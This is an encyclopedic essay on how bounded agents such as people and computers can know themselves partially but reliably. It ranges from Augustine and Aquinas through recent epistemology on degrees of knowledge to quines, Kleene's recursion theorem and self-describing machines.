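# Partial but reliable self-knowledge in bounded agents

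## What is the difference between knowing oneself and comprehending oneself?

Self-knowledge is what an agent knows about itself. Philosophers mostly use the word for knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). In everyday speech, it also includes a person's knowledge of what she is good at, what makes her lose her temper, and whether she will get up at six tomorrow.

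A person can know many things about herself without knowing everything, and she may not know some of those things very well. Theologians and philosophers have long distinguished such knowledge from comprehension, which means knowing a thing as fully and perfectly as anyone could. The distinction developed in debates about whether a human mind can know God, above all in the works of Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa, and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine also applied it to the human mind's knowledge of itself.

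The distinction between knowing and comprehending oneself applies to every bounded agent, meaning any agent with finite memory, computing time and precision. Such an agent can store only so many distinct things, must often answer before it has checked everything relevant, and cannot tell apart two quantities that are close enough together. People and computers are both bounded agents. The ideal reasoner in some logic textbooks is not, because it believes every consequence of its beliefs and uses no time or memory to work them out. An agent's bounds also limit how much there is to know about it, so it takes further argument to show that a bounded agent must know little about itself.

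### What there is to know about oneself

The objects of self-knowledge are a mixed lot. An agent may know, or fail to know:

- its present states: that it is in pain, believes the shop is open, or intends to leave;
- the causes of its actions: why it took the left-hand road, or snapped at a friend;
- its dispositions: what it would do if someone offered it a bribe;
- its abilities: whether it can swim a mile or prove a given theorem;
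- its future acts: what it will in fact choose tomorrow;
- its program: the rules that generate all of its behaviour. For a computer this is a text that somebody can print out. Nobody has such a text for a human being, though one can ask what it would contain.

An agent may be well informed under one of these headings and ignorant under the next. In *A Treatise on the soul and its origin*, Augustine describes a friend named Simplicius who had an astonishing memory. Augustine asked him for the second-to-last line of every book of Virgil, and Simplicius recited them at once. He could also give the lines before those, and he could recite backwards the speeches of Cicero he had learnt by heart, for as long as his friends liked. His friends were amazed, and he swore that he had had no idea he could do it. Simplicius presumably knew what he was thinking and feeling that day as well as anyone does,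 but he did not know what he was able to do, and Augustine holds that he could have found out only by trying.

Augustine had the same trouble with his own dispositions. In Book X of *The Confessions*, he admits that he does not know which temptations he can resist.

### Aquinas's definition

Aquinas defines comprehension in *How God is known by us*, the twelfth question of his *Summa Theologiae*, where he argues that the blessed in heaven see the essence of God but do not comprehend him. To comprehend something is to know it perfectly, which means knowing it as far as it is knowable. His example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A person who has the proof comprehends the theorem, but a person who accepts it because wise people or most people teach it does not. He holds the same truth, but the theorem can be proved and he does not have the proof.

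On this definition, how well a mind must know something to comprehend it depends on how well that thing can be known. Comprehending a provable truth requires knowing a proof of it, but a good estimate should be enough when nobody could do better. The definition applies to single truths as well as to whole things, so a mind might comprehend many particular truths about itself while falling far short of comprehending itself as a whole.

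Aquinas discusses the same subject in *De veritate*, a collection of disputed questions. He starts from the literal meaning of "comprehend", which is to contain something, as a cask contains wine. He then distinguishes two ways an object can exceed a knower's capacity. The earth is too large for the eye, so we see one part of it and miss the rest. We see all parts of the sun equally, but it is so bright that we see none of them as perfectly as its light would allow a stronger eye to see them.

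The theorem taken on authority is the same kind of case as the sun. The man who believes his teachers grasps what the theorem is about, what it asserts and how the two go together, but he lacks a better way of knowing all of that. So someone can fail to comprehend a thing without missing any part of it. The same can be true of self-knowledge. A man who knows that he drinks too much because his wife and his doctor both tell him so knows the whole fact, but he lacks the acquaintance with it that would come from watching his own evenings honestly. People like to picture the unknown in themselves as a hidden region, and some of it may be like that.

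Aquinas argues that no created mind can comprehend God. He reasons that a thing is knowable in proportion to how much actual being it has, so God, whose being is infinite, is infinitely knowable. A created mind sees God only by a light it receives from him, and that light is finite. Since a finite light cannot yield infinite knowledge, a created mind cannot know God as fully as God can be known.

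If the object to be known is a finite mind instead of God, the premise about infinity no longer applies, and nothing in the rest of the argument prevents a finite power of knowing from matching that object. Comprehension requires only such a match. In *Whether God comprehends Himself*, a later article of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that God comprehends himself perfectly because his power of knowing is as great as his being. The cask comparison gives the same result, because Aquinas notes in *De veritate* that a container must be at least as large as what it holds, and a mind is exactly equal to itself.

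Anyone who thinks that a finite mind cannot comprehend itself therefore needs a different reason. It may be that a full description of a thing does not fit inside the thing, that a reasoner cannot prove some truths about itself, or that self-examination takes time and changes what is being examined. These are separate claims with separate arguments, and Aquinas's theology supports none of them.

### Augustine on both sides

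Augustine thought he had met such an obstacle in himself. In the tenth book of *The Confessions*, he surveys his memory at length. It holds images of everything he has sensed, as well as the liberal arts, the laws of number, his past moods, and himself, including what he did, when, and where. This memory is a power of his own nature, yet he does not grasp all that he is. "Therefore is the mind too narrow to contain itself," he concludes. This puzzles him at once, because the part that the mind does not contain surely cannot be outside the mind.

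Some chapters later he is baffled that he can remember forgetfulness. If forgetfulness itself were present in his memory, it ought to erase what was already there. If only an image of it were present, forgetfulness itself must once have been there to leave the image. He is still quite certain that he remembers forgetfulness, though he cannot explain how.

In the tenth book of *On the Trinity*, he seems to take the opposite view, arguing that if the mind knows itself at all, it knows itself as a whole. Suppose, for instance, that the mind knows it is alive. The whole mind knows this, since a mind does not know things with only part of itself. The whole mind is also alive. So in knowing that it lives, the mind knows itself as a whole.

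He also argues from searching. If the mind has found part of itself and is looking for the rest, the found part is looking for the missing part, not for itself, and the missing part is not looking for anything. Neither part is looking for itself, so the mind is not looking for itself, contrary to the assumption.

The phrase "as a whole" is ambiguous here, and the argument depends on the ambiguity. It can mean that the whole mind does the knowing, or that the mind knows the whole of itself. When a woman knows her shoe size, the whole woman knows it, but no one would infer that she must also know her blood group. The example of being alive is more complicated because it is a fact about the entire mind. Still, knowing one fact about an entire thing doesn't imply knowing every fact about it, just as someone can know that a whole loaf weighs a kilo without knowing the recipe.

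The argument from searching fails at a similar point, because it treats missing information as a missing part of the mind. Someone who wonders whether she is jealous of her sister is searching with her whole mind for an answer about herself that she has not yet found.

Augustine saw at least some of this. "I do not say, it knows wholly," he writes in the middle of the argument, and claims only that what the mind knows, it knows as a whole. The argument establishes that a mind that knows itself is not divided into a part that knows and another part that can be inspected, but not that such a mind knows everything about itself.

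A defender could go further and hold that the mind has no parts, so whoever knows any of it knows all of it. Aquinas answers a parallel objection about God. The objection is that God is simple, so whoever sees God sees the whole of him and must comprehend him. Aquinas grants that the blessed see the whole but denies that they comprehend it, since they do not see it as perfectly as it can be seen. If that reply works for God, it works for a simple soul. Aquinas's reading of Augustine's tenth book is similarly modest. On his reading, the soul knows by itself that it is present, but not how it differs from other things, which is how some people have come to mistake it for something else.

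So the two books are easier to reconcile than they look. Later in the tenth book of *On the Trinity*, Augustine says every mind knows for certain that it exists, lives and understands. In the treatise that has the story of Simplicius, he says we are certain that we have memory, understanding and will, but have no idea how much they can do. He also says there that we cannot comprehend ourselves, although we are certainly not outside ourselves.

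The fifteenth of Augustine's *Eighty-Three Different Questions* (*De diversis quaestionibus LXXXIII*), a short text on the intellect that he wrote before the *Confessions*, does not fit so well. It opens with "Omne quod se intelligit, comprehendit se" (everything that understands itself comprehends itself). Augustine then argues that whatever comprehends itself is finite to itself, so the intellect, which understands itself, is finite to itself. He adds that the intellect would not wish to be infinite, since it loves itself and wants to be known to itself.

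Augustine does say that the intellect comprehends itself, but his verb can mean either grasping something loosely or containing it fully. A French translation, *Quatre-vingt-trois questions*, has the intellect "embrace" itself. Aquinas makes the same distinction in the *Summa*, between comprehending in the strict sense and comprehending in the looser sense of reaching a thing as opposed to failing to reach it. Augustine's sentence is true in the loose sense, which is compatible with partial self-knowledge, but false of human beings in the strict sense. Simplicius shows this, because he understood himself well enough to talk about himself but did not know one of the most remarkable things about himself.

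The two texts still disagree in substance. In the early text, the intellect can know itself because it is finite and can survey its own boundary. In the *Confessions*, Augustine calls memory a boundless chamber and can find no end to it. The early text is closer to the truth about the size of a bounded agent, but that doesn't settle whether the agent can carry out the survey.

### Descartes: complete and adequate knowledge

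In *On the Trinity*, Augustine also argues, from what the mind knows about itself, that the mind is not a body. Nawar (2021), in *Augustine's Master Argument for the Incorporeality of the Mind*, defends this argument against some of the main objections but raises several new objections to part of it. Readers have sometimes compared Augustine's argument with that of René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who found that he could not doubt "I think" and concluded that he was a thinking thing distinct from his body.

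Critics at once asked how Descartes could be sure that he had not left something out. Thomas Hobbes, in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, objected that Descartes had not ruled out that the thing that thinks is bodily. Antoine Arnauld, whose objections come fourth in the *Objections and Replies*, drew an analogy with geometry. A man may be certain that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle and yet doubt Pythagoras's theorem, although the theorem holds of that triangle by its nature. Arnauld suggested that someone might likewise be certain that he thinks and fail to notice that he is also a body.

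In the Fourth Replies (1641), Descartes distinguished complete knowledge from adequate knowledge. Adequate knowledge of a thing includes all its properties, while complete knowledge needs only enough of them to recognise the thing as a substance, something that can exist in its own right. Descartes claimed only complete knowledge of his mind and thought this was enough for his conclusion. Many readers have doubted that it was, but the distinction does not depend on whether his proof succeeds.

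Adequate knowledge in Descartes's sense requires knowing all of a thing's properties, whereas comprehension in Aquinas's sense depends on how well one knows them. If an infallible doctor gave a patient a complete list of her own properties and she accepted it on trust, she would have adequate knowledge of herself but would comprehend very little of what she knew.

Descartes added a remark that matters more for self-knowledge than the definitions do. He allowed that a created mind may well have adequate knowledge of many things, but said it cannot know that it does without a revelation, because it would have to know that God had put nothing into the thing beyond what it had found there. The point holds without the theology. An agent that has listed its motives and can think of no more has learnt only that its search found no others, and it needs a further argument to show that none exist.

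### Coverage, precision and depth

These examples point to several ways in which knowledge of a thing can be partial.

Coverage is how many of the facts an agent knows. A man may know that he is allergic to penicillin but not know his blood group. The eye's view of the earth and Simplicius's view of himself were both limited in coverage. Adequate knowledge, as Descartes defined it, would cover all of a thing's properties.

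Precision is how exactly the agent knows facts about itself. A woman may know that she weighs about seventy kilos, or that she is more annoyed than she was this morning, without knowing either more exactly. Her self-knowledge can be imprecise in this way even if it leaves out no facts.

Knowledge of a fact is deeper when it comes with more of the explanation. Many people know that coffee after four o'clock keeps them awake but can't explain why. Someone who believes the triangle theorem without having a proof also lacks depth, as does Augustine when he is sure that he remembers forgetfulness but cannot see how.

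The three vary independently. A dieter can know her weight to the nearest hundred grams and little else about her body, while a physiologist who understands thoroughly why caffeine delays sleep may misjudge how many cups he drank today. To comprehend oneself would be to reach the limit in all three at once. So we may learn very little about how much an agent knows from a proof that it cannot comprehend itself, because it might lack only one fact or a last decimal place. Theories of knowledge differ on whether anything short of the limit counts as knowledge at all.

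### Reliability

Partial knowledge is of little use to an agent whose beliefs about itself are mostly wrong. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it tends to yield true ones over a stated range of cases. Because reliability is a property of the method, a single belief can be true even when the method that produced it is unreliable, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

A claim about how reliable self-knowledge is must include the range of subjects it applies to. Augustine describes the familiar mistake of assuming we will remember something, not writing it down, and then being unable to recall it when we want it. The feeling "I shall remember this" may be an excellent guide for one's own address and a poor one for a shopping list of twenty items, so whether it is reliable depends on what we are trying to remember. Finding out how reliable it is over a given range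 requires checking the beliefs it produces, and beliefs about oneself can be hard to check.

Reliability is much weaker than infallibility or omniscience, which philosophers have sometimes claimed for self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an agent as infallible about its mental states if it cannot be mistaken that it is in a certain state, and omniscient about them if being in a state is enough for knowing that it is in it. For example, Kate trusts her mother, but she believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. She is not infallible, because she has a false belief about her own attitude, and she is not omniscient, because she doesn't know that she trusts her mother. Neither failure shows that she is unreliable about her attitudes in general. That depends on how often she is right when she forms her beliefs in the same way, and taking a therapist's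 word is a different way from asking herself how she feels.

An agent can also be more reliable by claiming less. Suppose a woman tells her family each morning when she will be home. If she says "this evening", she may be right on ninety-nine days in a hundred. If she says "between six and eight", she will be wrong more often, and if she says "at ten to seven", she will be wrong on most days, even though she knows her habits equally well in each case.

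## Can something be known only in part?

Most philosophers accept absolutism, the view that a person either knows a given fact or does not, with nothing in between. Absolutism is compatible with partial self-knowledge, because a person can know some facts about herself without knowing others. Gradualists reject absolutism and hold that a person can know the same fact better or worse.

An example will help compare these views. Martin knows from his family and his own observation that he is irritable before noon, but he does not know why. He tells himself that he is like an old van that runs badly until the engine has warmed up. This usually predicts his mood well, since he is short-tempered at breakfast and at ten, and good company by lunch. The actual cause is mild caffeine withdrawal, because he drinks a lot of coffee but on working days has none before his break at half past eleven. On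 Sundays he has coffee with breakfast and is cheerful by nine, which he attributes to its being Sunday.

### Knowing some of the facts

In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge*, Fred Dretske (2009, first published 1981) says that knowledge of a fact, unlike wealth, does not come in degrees. One wealthy person may be wealthier than another, but if two people both know that Paris is in France, neither knows it more. Dretske grants that we do make such comparisons about knowledge of people, places and topics. For example, a man may know the city better than we do, know more Russian history than his colleagues, or know his wife less well than his friends do.

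Gilbert Ryle made a similar point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Pavese quotes the passage in *Know-How and Gradability* (2017). A boy has partial knowledge of the counties of England if he knows some of them and not others, but he cannot have partial knowledge that Sussex is an English county: "Either he knows this fact or he does not know it."

The usual explanation is that knowledge has a threshold. Once a person has enough justification for a true belief, the belief is knowledge, and further evidence strengthens her justification without improving the knowledge. Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, objects that this explanation only describes what knowledge would be like if absolutism were true, and gives no reason to think it is true.

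For an absolutist, then, Martin simply knows that he is irritable before noon. He knows his temper only in part, because his temper is a subject that covers many facts. Pallagrosi (2024), in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees*, points out that absolutists can rank people by the sets of facts they know. The ranking is easy when one person knows everything another knows and more, but often each knows something the other doesn't. Martin knows what his irritation feels like, while his wife has noticed that he slams the cupboards, which he has not. To say which of them knows his temper better, we would have to decide which of these facts matters more.

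### Knowing part of an answer

Someone can also know a subject in part by knowing part of the answer to a question. On a simple account, which Pavese calls the counting approach, a person knows in part who came to a party if she knows, of some of the guests, that they came. Pavese shows that this account does not work for every question. Suppose John has learnt how to knead the dough for tagliatelle al ragù but not how to make the sauce. He knows in part how to make the dish, although he does not know even one complete way of making it. Likewise, someone who has learnt only the street number knows part of an address, although a street number is not a complete address.

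Pavese therefore proposes that complete answers have parts. When exactly one of the possible complete answers to a question is true, a true statement is part of that answer if it rules out some of the others, and the whole answer if it rules out all of them. Some questions, such as how to cook a dish, have several good answers, so we first choose one method and then ask about its parts.

On this account, a yes-or-no question has no partial answer, because ruling out "no" leaves only "yes". So nobody can know in part whether he is irritable before noon. But the fact that he is can be part of the answer to a broader question. If Martin knows he is irritable before noon but has never noticed that he is also irritable whenever he loses at chess, he knows in part when he is irritable. He may even know in part why, because he eats a good breakfast and can rule out hunger as the cause. It would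 be generous to call this partial knowledge, though. For Pavese, which parts count depends on context, and in most conversations we would probably want a more informative part.

Pavese developed the account in response to an argument about know-how. Ryle had observed that people can know in part, or to a limited degree, how to do something, but cannot know a fact in part. Opponents of the view that know-how is knowledge of facts have used this contrast against it. Pavese replies that "in part" applies to the answer to the question of how to do something. Suppose Martin knows that he should leave the kitchen when he feels his temper rising, but not what to say when he comes back. He then knows in part how to manage his temper, because he knows one part of a complete answer, and he knows that part outright.

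Pavese adds that a person can know of a method without knowing how to carry it out. Someone who watches Michael Phelps may learn that his way of moving is a way to swim and still be unable to swim. To know how, a person must grasp the method in terms of steps they can perform. Knowing how to do something better also doesn't always mean knowing more methods or more parts. The baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera knew one way to close a game, with a cut fastball, and Pavese says that he knew how to do it better than anybody else. She treats such comparisons separately, in a way she argues is also compatible with absolutism.

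### Knowing one fact better or worse

Gradualists think all this leaves something out. Hetherington begins with his knowledge that he has two hands. He also knows something of how it is that he has them, though a surgeon knows far more about the tendons and veins. Hetherington argues that whoever knows a fact knows at least a little of how it is, because the fact itself is the smallest part of how it is. Conversely, whoever knows anything of how it is that he has hands knows that he has them. He concludes that knowing a fact and knowing how it is are the same knowledge. Since a person can know more or less of how something is, she can know a fact better or worse.

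A pupil has the lowest degree of knowledge if she learns by rote, from a reliable source, that the earth orbits the sun, and knows nothing more about how it does so. Each further aspect she learns improves her knowledge of that fact. Hetherington measures the improvement from this starting point rather than from complete knowledge, because there may be infinitely many aspects, and then nobody could know them all. A surgeon would still know better than Hetherington does that he has hands. An agent may likewise be unable to comprehend itself, but it could still know a fact about itself much better than it did last year.

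On Hetherington's view, Martin knows better that he is irritable before noon as he notices his curt replies and slammed cupboards. It is less clear that learning the cause, missing coffee, would also improve this knowledge. In the more exact version of his theory, Hetherington counts the parts of whatever makes the statement true, and the missing coffee causes Martin's irritability without obviously being part of it. But Hetherington also thinks that an evolutionary biologist would know that he has hands better than other people would, which suggests that Hetherington would count the cause too.

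The main objection is that once a person knows a fact, there is nothing more of it to know. We can always learn more about a friend, and so come to know the same friend better. But when Martin notices the slammed cupboards, he learns a new fact, and his old knowledge doesn't change. Hetherington replies that this overlooks his view that knowing a fact is the same as knowing how it is. If he is right, knowing the fact usually includes knowing other truths that help make it up.

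The answer depends on the equation, and Hetherington's argument for the equation has a gap. He shows at most that anyone who has the one kind of knowledge has some amount of the other, which does not make the first kind a matter of degree. A woman is a parent if and only if she has some number of children, but a mother of five is not more of a parent than a mother of one. Hetherington also points out that knowledge of who, how and why comes in degrees, so a theory of knowledge would be simpler if knowledge of facts did too. That makes gradualism attractive, but it does not repair his argument for the equation.

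Pallagrosi argues for gradualism from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, which makes justification a part of knowledge. Absolutists agree that justification can be better or worse, but they can reply that a whole need not come in degrees just because one of its parts does. Legal adulthood depends on reaching a certain age, and age comes in degrees, but a woman of sixty is legally no more an adult than a woman of twenty.

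Ordinary speech offers some support for each side. Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, observes that we say someone knows something "well" or "better than" another person, but not that she knows a fact "a lot" or "more". He concludes that "know well" comes in degrees but "know" does not. Pavese thinks phrases such as "he knows very well that she is out" concern a person's evidence or confidence, or are fixed idioms. Hetherington does not want his theory to depend on usage, though he thinks the theory fits remarks such as "I know she's ill, but I don't know many details".

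Both sides can agree on everything Martin has noticed, so their dispute has so far seemed to be only about whether to call it more knowledge or better knowledge. Lai (2021), in *Epistemic Gradualism Versus Epistemic Absolutism*, argues that Hetherington's framing misses the real disagreement, and proposes that the two sides debate whether a threshold separates knowing from not knowing. Suppose the evidence about Martin's mornings built up over a year, from a remark by his daughter in January to his own certainty in December. If there is a threshold, he began to know at some point that year, even if nobody can say when, whereas if knowledge is a spectrum, there was no such point. Either way, he can know a good deal about himself without knowing everything.

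### Understanding in degrees

More facts do not always bring understanding, though an absolutist may say that Martin, who does not know why he is irritable, is only missing one more fact. In an example from Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), a man knows that a sample turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the sample was an acid, and that this is why the paper turned red. But he learnt each of these things from a different person in a different language and has not yet put them together, so he understands very little even though he knows the explanation.

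People may often be in this position about themselves. Martin may know that he has no coffee until half past eleven, that heavy coffee drinkers become irritable without it, and that his mood lifts around lunchtime, without ever having considered these facts together.

For Kelp, a person has maximal understanding of something if her knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected. This means that she knows every truth about the thing and about its place among other things, and that she bases each belief on whatever actually supports or explains it. The closer she comes to this ideal, the better she understands the thing. Kelp starts by defining maximal understanding because he thinks philosophers who look first for a minimum tend to set it too high. Some of them require knowledge of an explanation, for instance, but Galileo's thought experiment with two falling weights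 tied together can help someone understand why acceleration under gravity does not depend on mass without giving her an explanation.

He does not say how to measure the distance from the ideal. If Martin knows many unconnected facts about his temper, while his wife knows fewer but sees how they fit together, the theory does not determine which of them is closer to the ideal.

Understanding can also improve while the explanation stays the same. Suppose Martin's doctor correctly tells him that the cause is coffee, but then his sister, whom he trusts just as much, tells him it is his job. He takes a flask of coffee to work and is cheerful all morning, so he can now rule out the job. The doctor's explanation is no more complete than before, but Martin understands his mornings better. Kelp uses a case like this to argue against the view that ideal understanding consists only in knowing the best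 explanation.

We also say that someone understands a thing without saying how well. According to Kelp, such a statement is true if the person is close enough to the ideal that she would be able to do whatever task the context calls for if she had the necessary skills. Martin understands his moods when the task is to arrange meetings, because he knows enough to keep the morning free, but not when he and his doctor are trying to get rid of the irritability. The condition about skills allows for people like a dyslexic student who understands the material but cannot do the tests a teacher would normally use to check.

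Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, accept Kelp's framework as broadly correct but find it too general and too remote from scientific practice, since it does not explain how a scientist would acquire such comprehensive knowledge or what part theories play in it. They also think he draws the connections too narrowly, because a person's knowledge of a thing must fit her background beliefs as well as be internally coherent. Suppose Martin accepts his doctor's explanation but has always believed that he doesn't depend on anything. Everything he knows about his mornings may then be well connected but will still conflict with the rest of what he thinks of himself. This criticism seems especially apt for self-knowledge, because people have settled opinions about what they are like.

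### Models that are not strictly true

The discussion so far has left out Martin's comparison with a van because it is false, and nobody can know something false. Kelp imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the sea. He says that even if the story happened to be true, it would not advance her understanding, because she does not know it.

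The philosopher Catherine Elgin is more lenient, arguing in *True Enough* (2017) that a model can convey understanding without being strictly true. For example, physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which the molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but she holds that the model still conveys understanding because it highlights features it shares with real gases, and the differences do not matter for the purpose at hand. Hubert and Malfatti quote her remark that actual science, not only some ideal future science, provides an understanding of nature. Their own conditions for ideal understanding include sufficient truth and sufficient accuracy of representation.

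Martin and the van both perform badly early on and well later. The differences between them hardly matter if he only wants to know when to arrange a difficult conversation, but they matter a great deal if he wants to change anything. If he relied on the comparison, he might get up at four to be warmed up by nine, and he would then be irritable for longer. So he understands something about when he is irritable and almost nothing about why. A self-model like this can predict well for years, as long as nobody changes the routine it depends on.

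Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating objectual understanding*, separates several factors that are combined in such a verdict. He holds that a person understands a subject through a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory. How well she understands the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. As in Kelp's account, context determines how much is enough to count as understanding.

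Martin would have to mean the comparison with the van more or less seriously. He can use it easily. It fits the facts about when his moods occur on working days but not about what causes them, and years of mornings justify his trust in its predictions for those days. Baumberger also allows that a theory can provide understanding without explaining anything, so Martin could gain some understanding of his bad moods merely by sorting them into morning moods and chess moods.

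The dispute with Kelp is smaller than it looks. On working days, Martin's temper behaves roughly as if he were warming up. Martin can know this, and Kelp can count it towards Martin's understanding. But if Martin believes that he really is warming up, he has a false belief about himself as well as a useful one.

### Can an agent know how partial its knowledge is?

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, claims to prove that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The proof uses a standard model of knowledge from economics. Let Ω be the set of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, and it happens if the actual state is one of them. For any event E, KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened. Rathke makes two assumptions:

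- Truth: KE ⊆ E. If she knows that E has happened, it has happened.
- Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then KE ⊆ KF. If E cannot happen without F, then whenever she knows E she also knows F.

Rathke does not make the common further assumption that KΩ = Ω, which would mean that the agent always knows Ω, the event that happens in every state. So there may be states in which she does not know Ω. He writes ¬KΩ for the set of these states and interprets it as the event that she lacks knowledge of something.

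If the agent knew ¬KΩ, then by Truth the actual state would belong to ¬KΩ. But ¬KΩ is a subset of Ω, so by Monotonicity she would also know Ω, and the actual state would belong to KΩ. No state belongs to both sets, so there is no state in which she knows ¬KΩ, or in symbols K¬KΩ = ∅. Rathke adds that learning does not remove this limit. After learning something new, the agent can know that she did not know everything before, but the same proof applies to what she knows now.

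The proof is valid, but it does not support Rathke's interpretation. Ω is as trivial as the fact that it is either raining or not raining. By Monotonicity, anyone who knows any event also knows Ω. So in the states where ¬KΩ holds, the agent knows nothing, and the theorem shows only that she cannot know that she knows nothing. Truth alone implies this, because if she knew that she knew nothing, she would know something.

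An example shows that an agent can satisfy both assumptions and know that she does not know everything. A coin lies under a cup, and the only two states are heads and tails. The agent cannot tell which is actual, so K{heads} = ∅ and K{tails} = ∅, but she knows that it is one or the other, so KΩ = Ω. In each state she does not know how the coin landed, so "she does not know everything" is true in both states. It is therefore the event Ω, which she knows.

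The model's states can include facts about the agent, so the theorem also applies to self-knowledge. There it shows only that an agent cannot know that it knows nothing about itself, because knowing that would be self-knowledge. Monotonicity also describes a bounded agent poorly. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

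Martin can know that his self-knowledge is partial, because he can ask why he is irritable before noon and knows that he cannot answer. Finding out how partial it is would be harder. He could list every question about his temper that he can think of and count the ones he cannot answer, but the list would leave out whatever has never occurred to him, such as whether the timing of his coffee matters. Economists call this kind of gap unawareness. Descartes saw that failing to find anything more does not prove that the search is complete.

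Martin can still get some evidence about the size of the gap. If his family keep telling him things about his temper that he had never noticed, there are probably more he hasn't noticed. If they have told him nothing new for ten years, he may know most of it by now, or they may have given up telling him.

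## Can a finite system hold a complete description of itself?

Augustine worried that the mind is too narrow to contain itself, and this worry has a more exact modern form. If a system contains a complete description of itself, the description is part of what it has to describe. The system therefore seems to need a description of the description, and so on forever. Each description takes up room, so a finite system can't hold them all.

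Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the description covers. A computer program can write out its own text in full, but an agent cannot, with some exceptions, keep a full record of its present state in one part of itself.

### The map of England

The best-known illustration of the regress comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), he imagines that someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws a perfect map of England on it. The map must show every marking on the surface of the country, natural or artificial, and the map is itself such a marking. So it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, without end. If the series stopped at a last map with no map inside it, the map of England would be incomplete.

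Royce concluded that a perfect map would have to contain infinitely many maps, though he expected his opponent F. H. Bradley to conclude that such a map is self-contradictory. Royce used the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, which says that a system is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of a part that leaves something out. This is impossible for a finite system. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition because each can be paired with its double, and the doubles are only some of the whole numbers.

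Dedekind thought that a person's own thoughts passed this test too, since for every thought there is the further thought that one can think about it. A bounded agent doesn't have enough memory to think them all. Royce himself held that the self represents itself in this way only in its complete expression, not in our moment-to-moment mental life.

Suppose England is finite and consists of a billion tiny patches, each light or dark, and the map covers a million of them. A million patches cannot match a billion one to one, so the map would have to leave something out even if it didn't have to include itself. The basic problem in the finite case is a shortage of space.

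However, a description in words does not have to match its object detail by detail. Royce points out that the endless series of maps follows from a single plan, to draw a precise map of England within England. Anyone who knew the plan and had a map of the rest of the country could work out what the tenth or thousandth map looked like, and could calculate the point towards which the maps shrink. A short rule can replace an endless picture, and some computer programs describe themselves using such a rule.

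### A program that prints itself

The trick is easiest to see in an instruction for a person:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who obeys this will write the words once without quotation marks and once with them, producing an exact copy of the instruction. The words in quotation marks are only half of the instruction, so it did not have to contain a copy of the whole of itself.

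Programmers call a program that does the same thing a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the programming language Python and has 41 characters:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The computer first stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`, without running any commands in it. This text serves as a template with a gap marked `%r`. The last command, `print(s % s)`, fills the gap with a copy of the template in quotation marks and prints the result. (Inside a template, `%%` stands for a single percent sign.) The output is the same 41 characters as the program.

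The computer runs the last command and copies the template. The template contains the text of the whole program except for a gap, and the template itself fills that gap. The computer already has the template, so it can use the same text twice, as the pattern for the output and as the contents of the gap. A regress would begin only if the template had to contain a quoted copy of itself.

Before it runs, this program contains only half of its own description and a way of producing the rest. But a programmer can easily alter it to store the result instead of printing it. The computer's memory, which must be larger than the program, will then hold the program's complete text but not a complete description of the memory itself.

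The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem behind such programs, now called the recursion theorem. If a program can do something with a text it is given, some program can do the same with its own text. For example, one program can count its own characters, and another can check its own spelling.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a self-printing program exists. If every program has a number, and f is any computable rule that turns each program number into a program number, the theorem guarantees that for at least one number n, programs n and f(n) do the same thing. One such rule turns each number y into the number of a program that ignores its input and prints y. Under this rule, program f(n) prints n, so program n also prints n, which is its own number. Anyone who knows the numbering can then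 recover the program's text.

Svozil concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation (running any program) can contain a complete theory of itself. He adds that the system may still be unable to predict some of its own behaviour, and that no general method exists for finding such a theory. The theorem does not imply that every program can print itself, since one that only prints "hello" cannot. A programmer can add self-printing to any program, but this roughly doubles its length. This leaves open whether a machine that holds its own program can know that the program is its own.

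The mathematician John von Neumann used the same technique in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. His machine carries a tape that describes all of its parts except the tape. A constructing unit follows the tape as instructions to build a second machine. A copying unit then duplicates the tape, without interpreting it, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Similarly, a living cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins and copies the DNA when it divides.

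The tape describes hardware as well as a program, so it covers more than the 41 characters of Python do. But neither description explains its own language. Someone who had never heard of Python could not learn from the program what `print` means. The logician Kurt Gödel made a related point in a letter that appears in von Neumann's posthumous book on these machines and is quoted in Svozil's *Physical Unknowables*. Gödel wrote that no language can contain a complete account of itself, because it cannot define truth for its own sentences. A program can print all of its own text without being able to express which statements about that text are true.

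### The program and the present state

The text of a program normally stays the same while the program runs, which makes it easier to describe than the computer's total state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment. Much of that memory changes during the run, because the computer has to keep track of which command it has reached and store intermediate results. One program can therefore pass through an enormous number of total states.

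Writing down the total state takes time and changes the state. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* takes so long to describe a short stretch of his life that his autobiography falls further behind the longer he writes. According to Svozil, the philosopher Karl Popper was one of the first to apply such puzzles to physics, in two papers of 1950. Shandy could catch up if nothing happened to him for a few years. A computer can do something similar by keeping most of its memory unchanged while it makes its record, but it still needs room for the record.

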